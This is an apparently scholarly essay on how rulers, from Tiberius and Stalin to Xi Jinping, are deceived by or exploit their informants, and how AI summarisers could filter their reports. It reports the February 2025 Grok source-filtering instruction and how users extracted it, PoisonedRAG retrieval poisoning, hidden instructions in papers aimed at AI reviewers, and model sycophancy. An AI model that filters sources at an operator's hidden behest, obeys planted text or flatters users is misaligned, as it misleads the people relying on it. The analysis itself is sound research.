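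Historical cases support part of this scenario. Like the stories Montesinos told Fujimori, the night-time warning describes an urgent threat, comes from a single source and leaves no time to check. A system that reads everything would also control more of the ruler's information than Sejanus did.

The comparison is weaker on motive. Sejanus wanted power, and Harari has to suppose that the system wants something too. Researchers have deliberately trained models with concealed aims, so this isn't absurd. But the scene could unfold in the same way if the system has no aims and the defence minister's rival has edited its data, which wouldn't require solving any new technical problem.

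In the Roman example, Tiberius was supposedly a puppet, yet he destroyed Sejanus with one letter. But he relied on Macro, who took over the Guard, and Tacitus reports that Macro had the dying emperor smothered six years later. The ruler of a large party-state also rarely depends on one channel, because several competing agencies report to him. Software that only writes reports can't stop a minister from telephoning the ruler, though software that also manages his calls and diary might. Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, dismisses the whole book as alarmism based on shallow scholarship. The book's scholarship on this point is sound enough, but no ruler is known to have lost control to an algorithm.

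### How a language model writes the page

A language model can already write the summary an aide used to write, which is a more ordinary change. Typically, a search program first looks through the files for passages that seem relevant to the request. It passes a limited number of them to the model, along with standing instructions that the ruler never sees, and the model writes a page from this material.

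The operator can interfere before the model writes anything. If the hotel record that clears a general is in a folder the search program can't open, the summary will omit it even though the model made no mistake. The same happens if the program passes on only the top ten passages and the record ranks eleventh. The summary will also omit the record if the model is told to "report security incidents", because a night in a hotel isn't an incident.

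### One line in Grok's instructions

One added line of instructions can be enough to filter what an AI system reports. In a public case from February 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line to the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line was in the part of the instructions that dealt with search results, according to a user's post that the Latin Times reproduced.

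Users discovered the line about Musk and Trump by questioning Grok. One asked it to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, Musk's social network, and to print all the instructions it was following, eWeek reported. The list it printed included the line. A user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots on 23 February and briefly got Grok to criticise both men anyway, according to VentureBeat.

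Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, Musk was not involved, and the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. He also said the system was working as it should, since xAI let users see its instructions. The company is the only source for the claim about the employee.

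If the explanation is true, it is the more worrying one for a ruler, because one member of staff could change what millions of people read without his superiors noticing. Outsiders noticed within days because they could question the chatbot as often as they liked and already knew that the missing criticism existed. A ruler's private summariser might have five users who don't know what it is leaving out, and an operator can tell it not to reveal its instructions.

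Publishing an AI monitor's instructions doesn't settle whether they are fair. In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and users accused the chatbot of tilting to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). An operator could give a monitor a similar instruction about, for example, foreign ministry reports, and defend it as ordinary caution about sources.

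### Emphasis and doubt

A summary can mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) found that models' summaries changed the tone of the original text in about a quarter of cases and gave too much weight to its opening in about a tenth. In the same study, people read either product reviews or a model's summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Deciding whether to buy a product is very different from deciding whether to arrest a minister, but the readers of the summaries didn't know that the tone had shifted, and a ruler wouldn't either.

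An operator who knows about the weight on openings can put the accusation in the first document and the explanation in the ninth.

AI summaries also tend to leave out doubt. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often turned cautious findings about the people in a study into general claims, nearly five times as often as human summarisers did. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more. In a loyalty file, an informant might report that he thinks he may have seen the general with a plotter, and the summary might state that the two men met. Newer models may well be more careful, but an operator can still ask for "clear, decisive language", and few rulers would object to that.

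Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people were also more confident in a model's answer when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations were no more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the wording matched how sure the model was. Such wording would help a ruler only if whoever writes the model's instructions wants it.

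### Planted documents

Someone who can't change the instructions may still be able to add a document to the files. Zou and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested this on systems that search a collection of texts before answering. They wrote short texts in which one part resembled the question, so that the search would retrieve the text, and the other part supported a false answer. Adding five such texts per question to a collection of millions produced the false answer about 90% of the time.

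This attack differs from tampering with a model's training because the model stays the same and the text takes effect as soon as the search program can find it. Unlike the forged letters of Silvanus, the text only has to mislead the software, and the ruler may never see it. The forger does have to guess what the software will be asked, but that isn't hard for a ruler's summariser, since the obvious question is whether a particular general is loyal.

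An official could also hide instructions in his reports for the AI that reads them. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text or tiny type, telling any AI reviewer to be positive. Models have become better at ignoring such instructions, but the official loses little by trying.

Planted material probably works best when a search finds little else. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from a Russian network of websites in a third of its tests. Researchers who ran a separate test that year put the rate at only about 5%, and found that the chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects that reliable sources hadn't covered. A faction can create such a gap in a government archive by keeping other documents on the subject out of the search.

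### A summary that agrees with the ruler

Language models also tend to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher and trusted the model more.

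Companies have an incentive to let their AI models flatter users, because users reward it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained of absurd flattery. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

Courtiers flatter too, but a courtier who agrees with every suspicion becomes known for it, and he may hesitate to endorse one that could get a friend killed, whereas a model has no friends to protect. If the ruler asks why his defence minister has been avoiding him, the model is likely to list reasons for the avoidance, even though the minister may simply have been ill. The answer will look like a second opinion, but it will largely repeat the ruler's own suspicion with references added.

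An operator can exploit this without hiding any documents. He can add a note to the model's instructions describing what the ruler already thinks of each minister, and if anyone asks, he can say the note makes the summaries more relevant.

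## Is the ruler deceived, or does he use the reports?

A ruler who purges people after false reports may have been deceived, or he may have wanted the reports. Constantius apparently believed the letters forged in Silvanus's name, whereas Erdoğan's government had little incentive to question the Sledgehammer plans. From outside, both affairs began the same way, with an accusation and the fall of the accused. The difference matters because better information helps only a ruler who wants the truth.

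### Acting on accusations he doubts

A ruler may also act on reports that he knows are mostly wrong. Let q be the chance that an accused general really is disloyal, L the ruler's loss if he leaves a plotter in place, and K his loss if he removes a loyal man. Keeping the general costs him qL on average and removing him costs (1 − q)K, so he removes the general if

qL > (1 − q)K, which simplifies to q > K/(K + L).

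If a plotter would do him 19 times as much harm as the loss of a good general, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. In the earlier loyalty-score example, about 15% of the 59 people flagged were disloyal, so this ruler would dismiss all 59, knowing that about 50 were loyal.

Stalin used the same figure on 2 June 1937, when he told a meeting of senior commanders that citizens had a duty to report what they noticed and that a report was useful even if only 5% of it was true. He was talking about the value of denunciations, not about whom to shoot, but the executions of commanders began within two weeks.

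An operator can steer such a ruler without misleading him about the odds. The operator only has to raise a rival's apparent risk from 1% to 6%, which a rumour can do without a forged hard drive. Since the ruler expects most accusations to be false, he won't lose faith in the operator when one proves false. This calculation leaves out the chance that the accused man rebels, as Silvanus did.

### What Yezhov gave Stalin

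Nikolai Yezhov ran the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, from September 1936 to November 1938. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk counted about 15,000 reports that Yezhov sent Stalin in 20 months, or about 25 a day. Stalin and his closest colleagues also signed 383 lists of people to be sentenced. The lists contained about 44,000 names, most of them marked for death.

Nobody could check 25 reports a day, and some historians think Yezhov took advantage of this. J. Arch Getty suggested that Yezhov pushed certain investigations to promote an agenda that may have differed from Stalin's. Harrison (2016), in *Fact and Fantasy in Soviet Records*, rejects this "weak dictator" view and argues that its supporters mostly attack a straw man. There is no evidence that Stalin spent years planning mass murder, but it doesn't follow that his subordinates manoeuvred him into it.

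The better evidence against the view is that Stalin often announced the conclusion before anyone had looked for proof. When an officer attempted a mutiny in 1934, Stalin wrote that the man was "of course (of course!), not alone" and must be a Polish-German or Japanese agent. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) describes a letter in which he asked for certain people to be questioned to produce evidence against officers who had once belonged to an opposition party. In another, he ordered that a prisoner be tortured for information about "agents of Poland". If a police chief were deceiving the ruler, such stories would usually start with the police chief rather than the ruler.

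Stalin could also stop the mass arrests. He replaced Yezhov, his secret police chief, in November 1938, the arrests ended at about the same time, and Yezhov was dead by early 1940.

### The dossier from Berlin

Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a marshal and deputy defence commissar, was the most prominent officer purged. After the war Walter Schellenberg, who had worked for Heydrich, claimed that Heydrich's office had forged letters between Tukhachevsky and German generals, and that the file had reached Stalin through the president of Czechoslovakia. The historian Robert Conquest thought something like this might have happened. If so, a foreign intelligence service deceived Stalin into destroying his high command.

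A serious weakness of the story is that the prosecution of Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders didn't use a German file, and nobody has found one in the Soviet archives. A closed court sentenced them to death on 11 June 1937 on the basis of confessions, including one extracted from Tukhachevsky under torture, so Stalin evidently didn't need a file even if one existed.

Stalin had also seen a similar accusation before. In 1930 the secret police sent him statements from two arrested officers that Tukhachevsky was planning a coup. Stalin had this investigated and wrote to Molotov that the man was "100 percent clean". The evidence in 1937 was no better, but this time he accepted it. Hitler did much the same with the file on General Fritsch, which he rejected in 1936 and used in 1938. In both cases the ruler's wishes seem to have changed more than the evidence.

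### Testing the purge of the Red Army

Zakharov and Sonin tried to infer from the pattern of arrests what Stalin thought he was doing. They begin with a simple model of 12 generals, each connected to several of the others, and a dictator who can remove four. Any general might start a plot, which spreads along some of his connections, and the coup succeeds if enough generals join.

If the dictator doesn't know who is plotting, he does best to spread the arrests evenly, taking every third general around the circle, so that no large group of connected men remains. Zakharov and Sonin call this a preventive purge. If he can identify one plotter, he should arrest that man and the people around him, which they call an informed purge. Arrests should therefore cluster if the dictator is reacting to a plot, or thinks he is, and be spread out if he is only guarding against one.

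They then collected biographies of the officers who held general-grade ranks at the end of 1936. Of the 1,864 men appointed to these ranks, 1,844 were still alive when the main wave of arrests began in May 1937. The NKVD arrested 1,085 of them, about 58%. At least 780 (42%) were executed, up to 161 went to prison camps, 28 died in custody before trial, and at least 117 were later freed. The danger rose with rank. Among officers whose fate is known, half of the brigade commanders were killed or imprisoned, compared with 62% of division commanders and 87% of officers of higher rank.

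Zakharov and Sonin used the full service records available for 1,404 officers to identify 6,749 pairs of an officer and his immediate superior, then compared what happened to the two men in each pair. The correlation never exceeded 0.043, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two men always shared the same fate. Weighting the pairs by how long the men had served together raised it only to 0.057. Officers who had served under Tukhachevsky or his co-defendants ran a slightly higher risk of arrest in the spring of 1937, while that case was under way, but not afterwards.

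Other characteristics mattered far more.

- Latvians had a 90% chance of death or prison, compared with 53% for ethnic Russians with otherwise similar records. Their risk was no higher than the Russians' until the last quarter of 1937, when Yezhov ordered a nationwide operation against Latvians.
- Officers who had visited Germany on official exchanges were about 13 percentage points more likely to be killed or imprisoned.
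- A 40-year-old had a 66% chance and a 60-year-old a 38% chance. Zakharov and Sonin take youth at a given rank as a sign of ability, and conclude that Stalin aimed at his most competent officers, much as the vizier model would predict.

Many of Tukhachevsky's men survived the purge, which is good evidence that the Berlin dossier did not cause it. If Stalin had believed in a conspiracy around Tukhachevsky, we would expect him to have purged those men.

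The scattered arrests are weaker evidence that nobody deceived Stalin, because a ruler whose police chief keeps telling him that spies are everywhere would also scatter his arrests. The historian Peter Whitewood argues that Stalin approved the wider terror only after he became convinced of a large conspiracy in the army. The records may also understate personal ties, because officers changed posts so often. Half of the pairs had served together for less than ten months, which is hardly long enough for one officer to become the other's accomplice. Connections still had some effect, since the arrest of any past or present commander raised an officer's own risk of arrest on a given day by about 28%.

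Veterans of the First Cavalry Army, a civil-war unit close to Stalin, were about 12 percentage points less likely to be killed or imprisoned. Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, was one of them. He had to approve arrests of senior officers, and he sometimes saved men he knew. So Stalin chose the most prominent victims and the categories of people treated as dangerous, but a faction could still protect some of its friends.

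### How to read a fabricated file

Harrison's method starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that a communication conveys both what its author says and the fact that he needs to say it. A reader can learn very little about Japan from a confession to spying for it, but may learn a good deal about what the interrogator's superiors expected that year.

Harrison argues that Soviet investigators could fill gaps in the evidence only with inventions that confirmed the leader's beliefs. Stalin believed that enemies inside the country worked for enemies outside it, and that the most dangerous ones were Party members. He also believed that experienced conspirators leave no documents, so a lack of proof could count as a sign of guilt. After his death, the contents of the files changed along with the leaders' beliefs. His successors still expected to find foreign enemies, but they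 wanted independent facts before they allowed an arrest.

This lets a reader judge the parts of a file separately. The foreign spymaster and the hidden network are probably there because every file of that year had them. The dates, postings and meetings may well be accurate. An operator's own interests are most likely to show in the choice of this man over his colleague in the next office.

Harrison concludes that the distortions came from a duty to conform and not from a wish to manipulate power from below. But Stalin's beliefs determined what kind of plot investigators had to find more than whom they accused. An investigator who had to find a German spy on the staff of a military district could still choose which officer to accuse. Zakharov and Sonin note that the NKVD could treat any operational mistake as sabotage, which gave it almost unlimited choice of whom to accuse. Harrison's examples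 are also mostly obscure people, such as a teacher and a pensioner, whom no faction needed to remove.

### The Leningrad affair

By the late 1940s Stalin's subordinates were competing to succeed him. Andrei Zhdanov, who had run Leningrad, died in August 1948, leaving several protégés in high posts. They included Nikolai Voznesensky, who headed the state planning agency, and Alexei Kuznetsov, the Party secretary who supervised the security services. Their main rivals were Georgy Malenkov and Lavrenty Beria.

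The first accusations were small and partly true. Leningrad officials had held a national trade fair in January 1949 without proper permission from Moscow, and someone had falsified votes at a local Party conference. Malenkov went to Leningrad in February to investigate. Voznesensky's agency was accused of setting a growth target too low and, later, of losing secret papers. By the end of the year the accusations had grown into a charge of treasonous conspiracy. Voznesensky, Kuznetsov and four others were shot on 1 October 1950.

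Soviet leaders kept changing their account of who had deceived the ageing Stalin, and each time they blamed someone they had defeated. In 1954 a Soviet court condemned the former security minister, Viktor Abakumov, partly for fabricating the case. In his 1956 speech to the Party congress, Khrushchev said that Beria had supplied Stalin with fabricated statements, anonymous letters and rumours. In 1957, when Malenkov tried to remove Khrushchev, Khrushchev's side blamed Malenkov.

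Yoram Gorlizki and Khlevniuk, who worked from the Soviet archives for *Cold Peace* (2004), see Stalin as in charge. Two facts support them. In January 1950, while the accused were in prison, the regime restored the death penalty, which it had abolished in 1947, and no subordinate could have done that without Stalin's knowledge. Stalin had also called Khrushchev to Moscow in December 1949, which gave the winners a new competitor. The rivals probably chose the victims and found the offences, while Stalin decided how far the matter would go.

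### China's generals, 2023–2026

Xi Jinping's purge of the Chinese military raises the same question, but much less of the evidence is public. The purge began in July 2023 with the commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls the country's missiles. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who have missed meetings they should have attended.

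Joel Wuthnow, who studies the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, tested the competing explanations against career records. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) uses a Pentagon list of 43 officers who fell between 2023 and December 2025. Many observers had described a factional war between Zhang Youxia and a supposed "Fujian clique" around He Weidong and Miao Hua. Zhang was the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body that commands the armed forces. He Weidong was also a vice-chairman, and Miao handled personnel.

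Most of the 43 had no career link to He or Miao. Eighteen had served in the same command or region as He at the same time, and 10 had a similar tie to Miao. Only four, including He and Miao themselves, had served in the 31st Group Army, where the clique supposedly formed. The man who was He's political commissar from 2019 to 2022 kept his job.

Wuthnow thinks a clean-up to prepare for war explains the purges better, because Xi wants the military to reach a set of goals by 2027. Before June 2024, when Xi told his commanders to widen the fight against corruption, 13 of 15 purged officers came from the Rocket Force or the equipment department. Afterwards, 21 of 25 came from elsewhere. It looks as if investigators widened their search as they found more corruption. Wuthnow accepts that politics played some part, especially in the fall of Zhang Youxia, which came after the period covered by the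 list of purged officers.

The figure of 18 out of 43 is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how many of the generals who kept their posts had also served with He. If only one in ten had, the figure would suggest that someone was going after his network, but if two in five had, it would be no evidence of that. Zakharov and Sonin could make this kind of comparison because they had records for the survivors too.

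A real clean-up could also serve a faction, since someone decided where to look first. Wuthnow notes that the purge reached the leaders of the political department, the military courts and the legal commission, which were all supposed to watch the army. Only the military's Discipline Inspection Commission, which ran the investigations, was untouched.

### The investigator who rose

General Zhang Shengmin, a former political commissar in the Rocket Force with little operational experience, headed that commission. A May 2026 New York Times account, republished by the Deccan Herald, describes how his power grew as the campaign widened. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, told the paper that surveillance technology had most likely helped by letting investigators look into the lives and finances of officers and their families.

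According to Christopher Johnson, another former American intelligence officer, the break came when Xi wanted to make Zhang Shengmin a vice-chairman of the CMC. Zhang Youxia and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli, objected that promoting an investigator so high would make the military look unserious. The promotion went through in October 2025. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of both men, which left Zhang Shengmin as the only member of the CMC besides Xi.

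On 29 October 2026 the Party promoted him to the Politburo, and ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) again described him as the only other member. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reported that the Party had expelled the two objectors in September, accusing them of disloyalty, corruption and forming "cliques and factions".

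Zhang Shengmin is no longer the military's chief investigator, however. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese President Xi Jinping appoints new military anti-corruption chief* (2026) reported in July that Xi had given that post to Zhang Shuguang. Xinhua's official biography of Zhang Shengmin from October lists him as a deputy secretary of the Party-wide CCDI. In November, Wright's *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (2026) still credited him with having led the purge. If the new investigator is his protégé, the change may mean little. If not, Xi has taken the files away from his most powerful general, which a captured ruler would find hard to do.

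The sequence is equally consistent with an investigator using his reports to clear his own path to the top and with a ruler using the investigator to remove generals who had become too powerful. To Vima's *How China's Xi Purged His Big Brother to Achieve Absolute Power*, a Wall Street Journal report, notes that Xi removed five of the commission's seven members and left most of the seats empty. Analysts cited in the report say he has turned the commission into something like a personal secretariat. Xi therefore gained more power than anyone else.

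Xi may not have needed a secret report to purge Zhang Youxia. The Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia’s Purge to 2027 Preparations* cites articles in the army's newspaper as evidence that the two men disagreed about military development and that joint training under Zhang had fallen behind Xi's goals, both of which Xi could have seen for himself.

SinoInsider (2026), a consultancy that relays unnamed sources, reported that Xi had sent a team to examine Zhang Youxia's years as commander in Shenyang, and that the team stayed in hotels because Zhang had friends on the bases. If this is true, somebody worried that local officers would interfere with the evidence. But staying in hotels would not have guarded against the team's own biases, and the team was looking for evidence after Zhang had already been removed.

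The career records and the journalists' sources can't show what Xi read before he decided, whether any of it was false, or who wrote it. Culver's remark about surveillance is an informed guess that doesn't identify a system, and nobody has shown that AI picked out any of these generals.

### How a willing ruler becomes easy to deceive

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023), Egorov and Sonin offer a reason why a ruler might move from using false reports to believing them. They describe a regime in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression removes rivals, which makes the ruler less likely to lose power, but it also makes losing power more dangerous, because a ruler who has killed or jailed his opponents can't expect to retire safely. With more to lose, he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones. They give him worse advice, and the better-informed people who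 might have prevented a disaster have no say.

The cut-off from the start of this section shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that after years of purges the loss from sparing a plotter grows from 19 times the cost of removing a loyal man to 99 times. The cut-off drops from 5% to 1%. In the earlier example, 1% of all officials were disloyal, so an average official with nothing against him would now be at the limit. The ruler would hardly need a report to remove somebody, and his operators could bring down almost anyone with the slightest hint. (This extends Egorov and Sonin's argument and isn't part of their model.)

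Their theory starts from regimes that made disastrous choices, so it can't show how often repression leads to such choices. Many repressive rulers have died in office without invading another country.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay, that AI could make this worse. Autocrats lack the awkward feedback that elections and a free press provide, and may hope that data will replace it. But the data come from a society that their own policies have shaped, so a system built on them will tend to confirm what the ruler already believes. He will trust the answer more because it seems to come from a neutral machine.

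Harari worried that an algorithm might take control of a dictator. Farrell, Newman and Wallace describe a dictator who stays in control and becomes steadily more wrong. This could happen with less capable AI, and Stalin's files show that it can happen with none. His interrogators sent him thousands of pages of confessions that repeated what he already believed.

Software can also show a ruler what his officials would rather hide, as when Zhejiang's system matched payments that separate departments had each passed as correct. Fear is less likely to distort bank records and satellite images than a provincial secretary's reports. The argument of *Spirals of Delusion* is therefore more convincing for loyalty than for rents and tenders, where such records exist.

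### Do people believe a machine's accusation?

Whether a ruler would give a machine's answer this extra trust depends partly on psychology, and experiments give mixed results. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that ordinary people changed their estimates more when they thought advice came from an algorithm than from other people. American national-security professionals relied on the algorithm less than the lay participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it had done better than the human alternative.

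A ruler who arrests a general flagged as disloyal can take the absence of a coup as proof that the system was right. He may therefore never see the system make a mistake, which is what put Dietvorst's volunteers off algorithms.

The most relevant work on officials comes from the Netherlands, where Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from a human or an algorithm. The civil servants didn't show this bias, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them wary.

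How much people rely on AI seems to depend on how much they know about it, but the relationship is not linear. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a military setting. People with almost no experience of AI were a little too suspicious of it, people with slight knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the best informed. A ruler who has only sat through a few demonstrations might therefore rely on AI too much.

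Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied real sentencing decisions by judges in the American state of Virginia, who received a risk score for each offender. They found that the scores affected sentences, but that judges routinely overrode them to be lenient with young offenders, whom the scores rated as high risk. The judges also used the scores less over time.

The judges, and the Dutch participants who held stereotypes, seem to have used advice when it suited them, so the experiments don't support the idea that officials obey whatever the screen displays. However, none of these people had absolute power, and most of the experiments are older than the language models now in wide use. A ruler who uses advice this selectively will call the system objective when it accuses someone he fears and faulty when it accuses a friend.

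### Signs an outsider could look for

| What to look at | Suggests a deceived ruler | Suggests a willing one |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | The accusation came before he showed any hostility | He asked for evidence against a person or group |
| Earlier accusations | This was the first he had heard of it | He had dismissed a similar charge when he needed the man |
| Pattern of arrests | They cluster around the person named in the report | They spread across every group he fears |
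| Who gained | The operator's friends got the posts | He left the posts empty or took over their powers |
| Contrary evidence | He ordered an inquiry and changed course | He ignored it, or punished whoever brought it |
| After the lie came out | He restored the victims or their names | He punished the accuser and left the victims condemned |

No single row of the table settles a case. A ruler may give posts to an operator's friends as a reward for work he ordered, and a ruler who sees enemies everywhere may order scattered arrests. Punishing the accuser proves very little, since a deceived ruler will want revenge and a willing one will want a scapegoat. What he does for the victims is more informative. Emperor Wu executed Jiang Chong's family, but he also built a palace in memory of his dead son. Stalin got rid of Yezhov and let at least 95 arrested officers return to the army, but Tukhachevsky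 was not cleared of treason until 1957, four years after Stalin's death.

How a ruler responds to evidence against the reports is probably the best guide to whether he is deceived, because he has something to lose by admitting a mistake while he still benefits from it. He loses less by claiming later that he was deceived, and he usually makes such claims about people he has already defeated.

AI systems could provide a kind of evidence that historians of Stalin lack. If a platform records the time of every search and every change to a score, the log would show whether an operator first looked up the defence minister a month before the ruler complained about him or the morning after.

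## How a ruler can check what he is told

A log of the operator's searches protects a ruler only if someone other than the operator tells him what it shows. He needs an independent channel, a source of information that the operator neither controls nor supplies with data. Rulers have tried to get one by setting agencies against each other, corresponding privately with officials, holding secrets over their security chiefs and, more recently, installing machines. Each method has worked somewhere, but officials have found ways around most of them, and none helps a ruler who doesn't want to know the truth.

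### Two agencies instead of one

If an operator hides the record that clears a general, a second agency with friends in the general's faction may bring it to the ruler. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) works out when competing reporters are enough to reveal the truth, assuming they can hide evidence but can't forge it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition, the full truth comes out if at least one reporter wants it known, whatever it is. The general's friends and enemies together meet this condition, because his friends will produce the evidence if he is innocent and his enemies will if he is guilty.

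That condition can be hard to meet. A general who belongs to no faction may have no friends in either agency. Both may want him gone, or want the bigger budget that a plot would justify. Even a friendly agency must have the record in its own files. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among the people reporting to a decision-maker is not generally enough when he is unsophisticated or badly informed, although it can be if their interests are strongly opposed. A shrewd and well-informed ruler may not need competition at all.

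Marco Battaglini (2002) showed how a ruler can learn from two reporters who are free to lie. Suppose one inspector hates the provincial governors but doesn't care about the generals, while another hates the generals but doesn't care about the governors. Both know the facts about both groups. The ruler should believe the first inspector only about the generals and the second only about the governors, because neither gains by lying about the group he is trusted on. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simplified version on volunteers, with two questions and two possible answers to each. Two reporters gave the decision maker more information than one did, though how much depended on where their interests matched his.

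This method works only if the ruler knows who hates whom, and factions hide this. An inspector who has no stake in the army now may also gain one later, for example if a general offers the inspector's son a job.

### What a second accusation is worth

Suppose 50 of a ruler's 1,000 officials are disloyal, or 5%. An agency accuses 90% of the disloyal officials and 20% of the loyal ones. The chance that an accused official really is disloyal is then

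(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.045 / 0.235, or about 19%.

The table adds a second agency with the same error rates.

| What the ruler hears about an official | Disloyal officials | Loyal officials | Chance that he is disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only agency accuses him | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Two independent agencies accuse him | 40.5 | 38 | 52% |
| One accuses him and an independent one clears him | 4.5 | 152 | 3% |
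| Two agencies that always err together accuse him | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The second agency is useful mainly when it disagrees with the first. A ruler who removes anyone with more than a 5% chance of disloyalty would remove all 235 people on a single agency's list. If he also listened to an independent agency, he would spare 152 of the 190 loyal people on that list, but he would leave four or five disloyal people in place.

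The ruler gains nothing from a second agency if both agencies draw on the same database and repeat its mistakes. This can happen without a conspiracy. If a clerk attaches Captain Frisch's record to General Fritsch's file, both agencies will find it there. If the ruler thinks their accusations are independent, he is worse off than with one agency, because he will put the chance that the accusation is true at 52% when it is still 19%. Partial overlap also removes much of the benefit. If the agencies err together half the time and independently the other half, two accusations raise the chance to only 27%.

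A faction with access to the shared database can therefore plant one record and get two accusations. It can also influence the agencies. If one agency clears everyone the other accuses, out of spite, its opinion is useless. And if each agency is afraid of missing a plot that its competitor finds, both will accuse more freely. If this raises the share of loyal officials whom each agency accuses from 20% to 40%, an official accused by both agencies independently would have a 21% chance of being disloyal, hardly more than a single accusation indicated before.

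Governments have good reasons to pool data anyway. Science and Technology Daily's *New Stage in China's Digital Governance Transformation* (2025) describes a guideline that tells Chinese authorities at every level to avoid "fragmented" construction of AI systems. It encourages provinces to set up unified platforms so that departments can reuse each other's models. The guideline covers ordinary administration, where duplication mostly wastes money, but the discipline inspectorates are also starting to pool their systems. In his January 2026 work report, Li Xi, who heads the CCDI, called for merging the functions of five platforms, including a big-data centre, and gradually sharing them. He also called for strict approval for collecting and querying data. Such approvals limit who can see a record, but if the record is wrong, two inspectors with permission will still see the same error.

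Pooling records does catch things that separate agencies miss, such as the Ningbo official's two incompatible payments. A ruler could get some of the benefits of both pooling and separation by letting agencies compare records while each keeps its own originals, so that any disagreement between them stays visible. This costs more and requires someone to compare the records.

### What divided services cost

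Many dictators have deliberately divided their security services. Kim Jong Il gave North Korea's services unclear, overlapping responsibilities, and Suharto ran Indonesia's generals through several informal chains of command that had only him in common. Greitens (2013) argues in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* that such divisions protect a ruler against coups but leave him with worse intelligence. The study compares Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea under authoritarian rule, using archives and more than 140 interviews.

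A ruler who mainly fears his own elite wants several rival services, staffed by narrow groups he trusts, so that no single chief can overthrow him, while one who mainly fears the population wants a single service with informants everywhere. He can't have both, and rulers tend to choose according to what they fear most when they take power. Divided services are also more violent, partly because they don't know enough to pick their targets. Greitens's later book, *Dictators and their Secret Police*, classes Taiwan's services as unified from 1955. Taiwan's government killed thousands of people in the early years of authoritarian rule but executed almost nobody in its last two decades.

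This intelligence is mostly about citizens, so a divided service doesn't necessarily know less about generals. A rival agency might be very good at watching the other agency's chief. But the way rulers recruit for such services is also a problem, because officials from the same few families share friends and enemies. Two agencies full of them may be no more independent than two that share a database. Saddam Hussein's younger son Qusay, for example, ran a security directorate of 5,000 men from the family's Tikrit clan.

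AI makes the trade-off between independent agencies and good intelligence look easier than it is. A ruler can keep his agencies separate and still combine what they know on one platform, which would recover much of the intelligence lost by dividing them but remove the independence he divided them to get.

### Letters that nobody else opens

The emperors of China's Qing dynasty tried to bypass their agencies. Ordinary reports passed through several offices, whose staff copied and summarised them before the emperor saw them. In the 1690s the Kangxi emperor began asking trusted men in the provinces to write to him privately as well. Cao Yin, who managed the imperial textile works in Nanjing, sent him news of harvests, prices and local officials. Kangxi warned him not to let anyone else write these letters, which historians call palace memorials. Kangxi wrote his comments on the letters in red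 ink and sent them back.

His son, the Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1722 to 1735, let more than a thousand officials write to him in this way. He gave senior officials locked boxes, and only he and they had the keys. A governor could no longer be sure that his own subordinate wasn't writing about him. Because the writers didn't see each other's letters, matching accounts from two of them were much better evidence than matching accounts from two clerks who had read the same file.

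Reading the memorials took up much of the emperor's time. Yongzheng read dozens on a busy day, often late into the night. He and his successors came to rely on a small Grand Council to help with the paperwork. The memorials had bypassed the old gatekeepers, but the council's members became new ones and were soon among the most powerful men in the empire.

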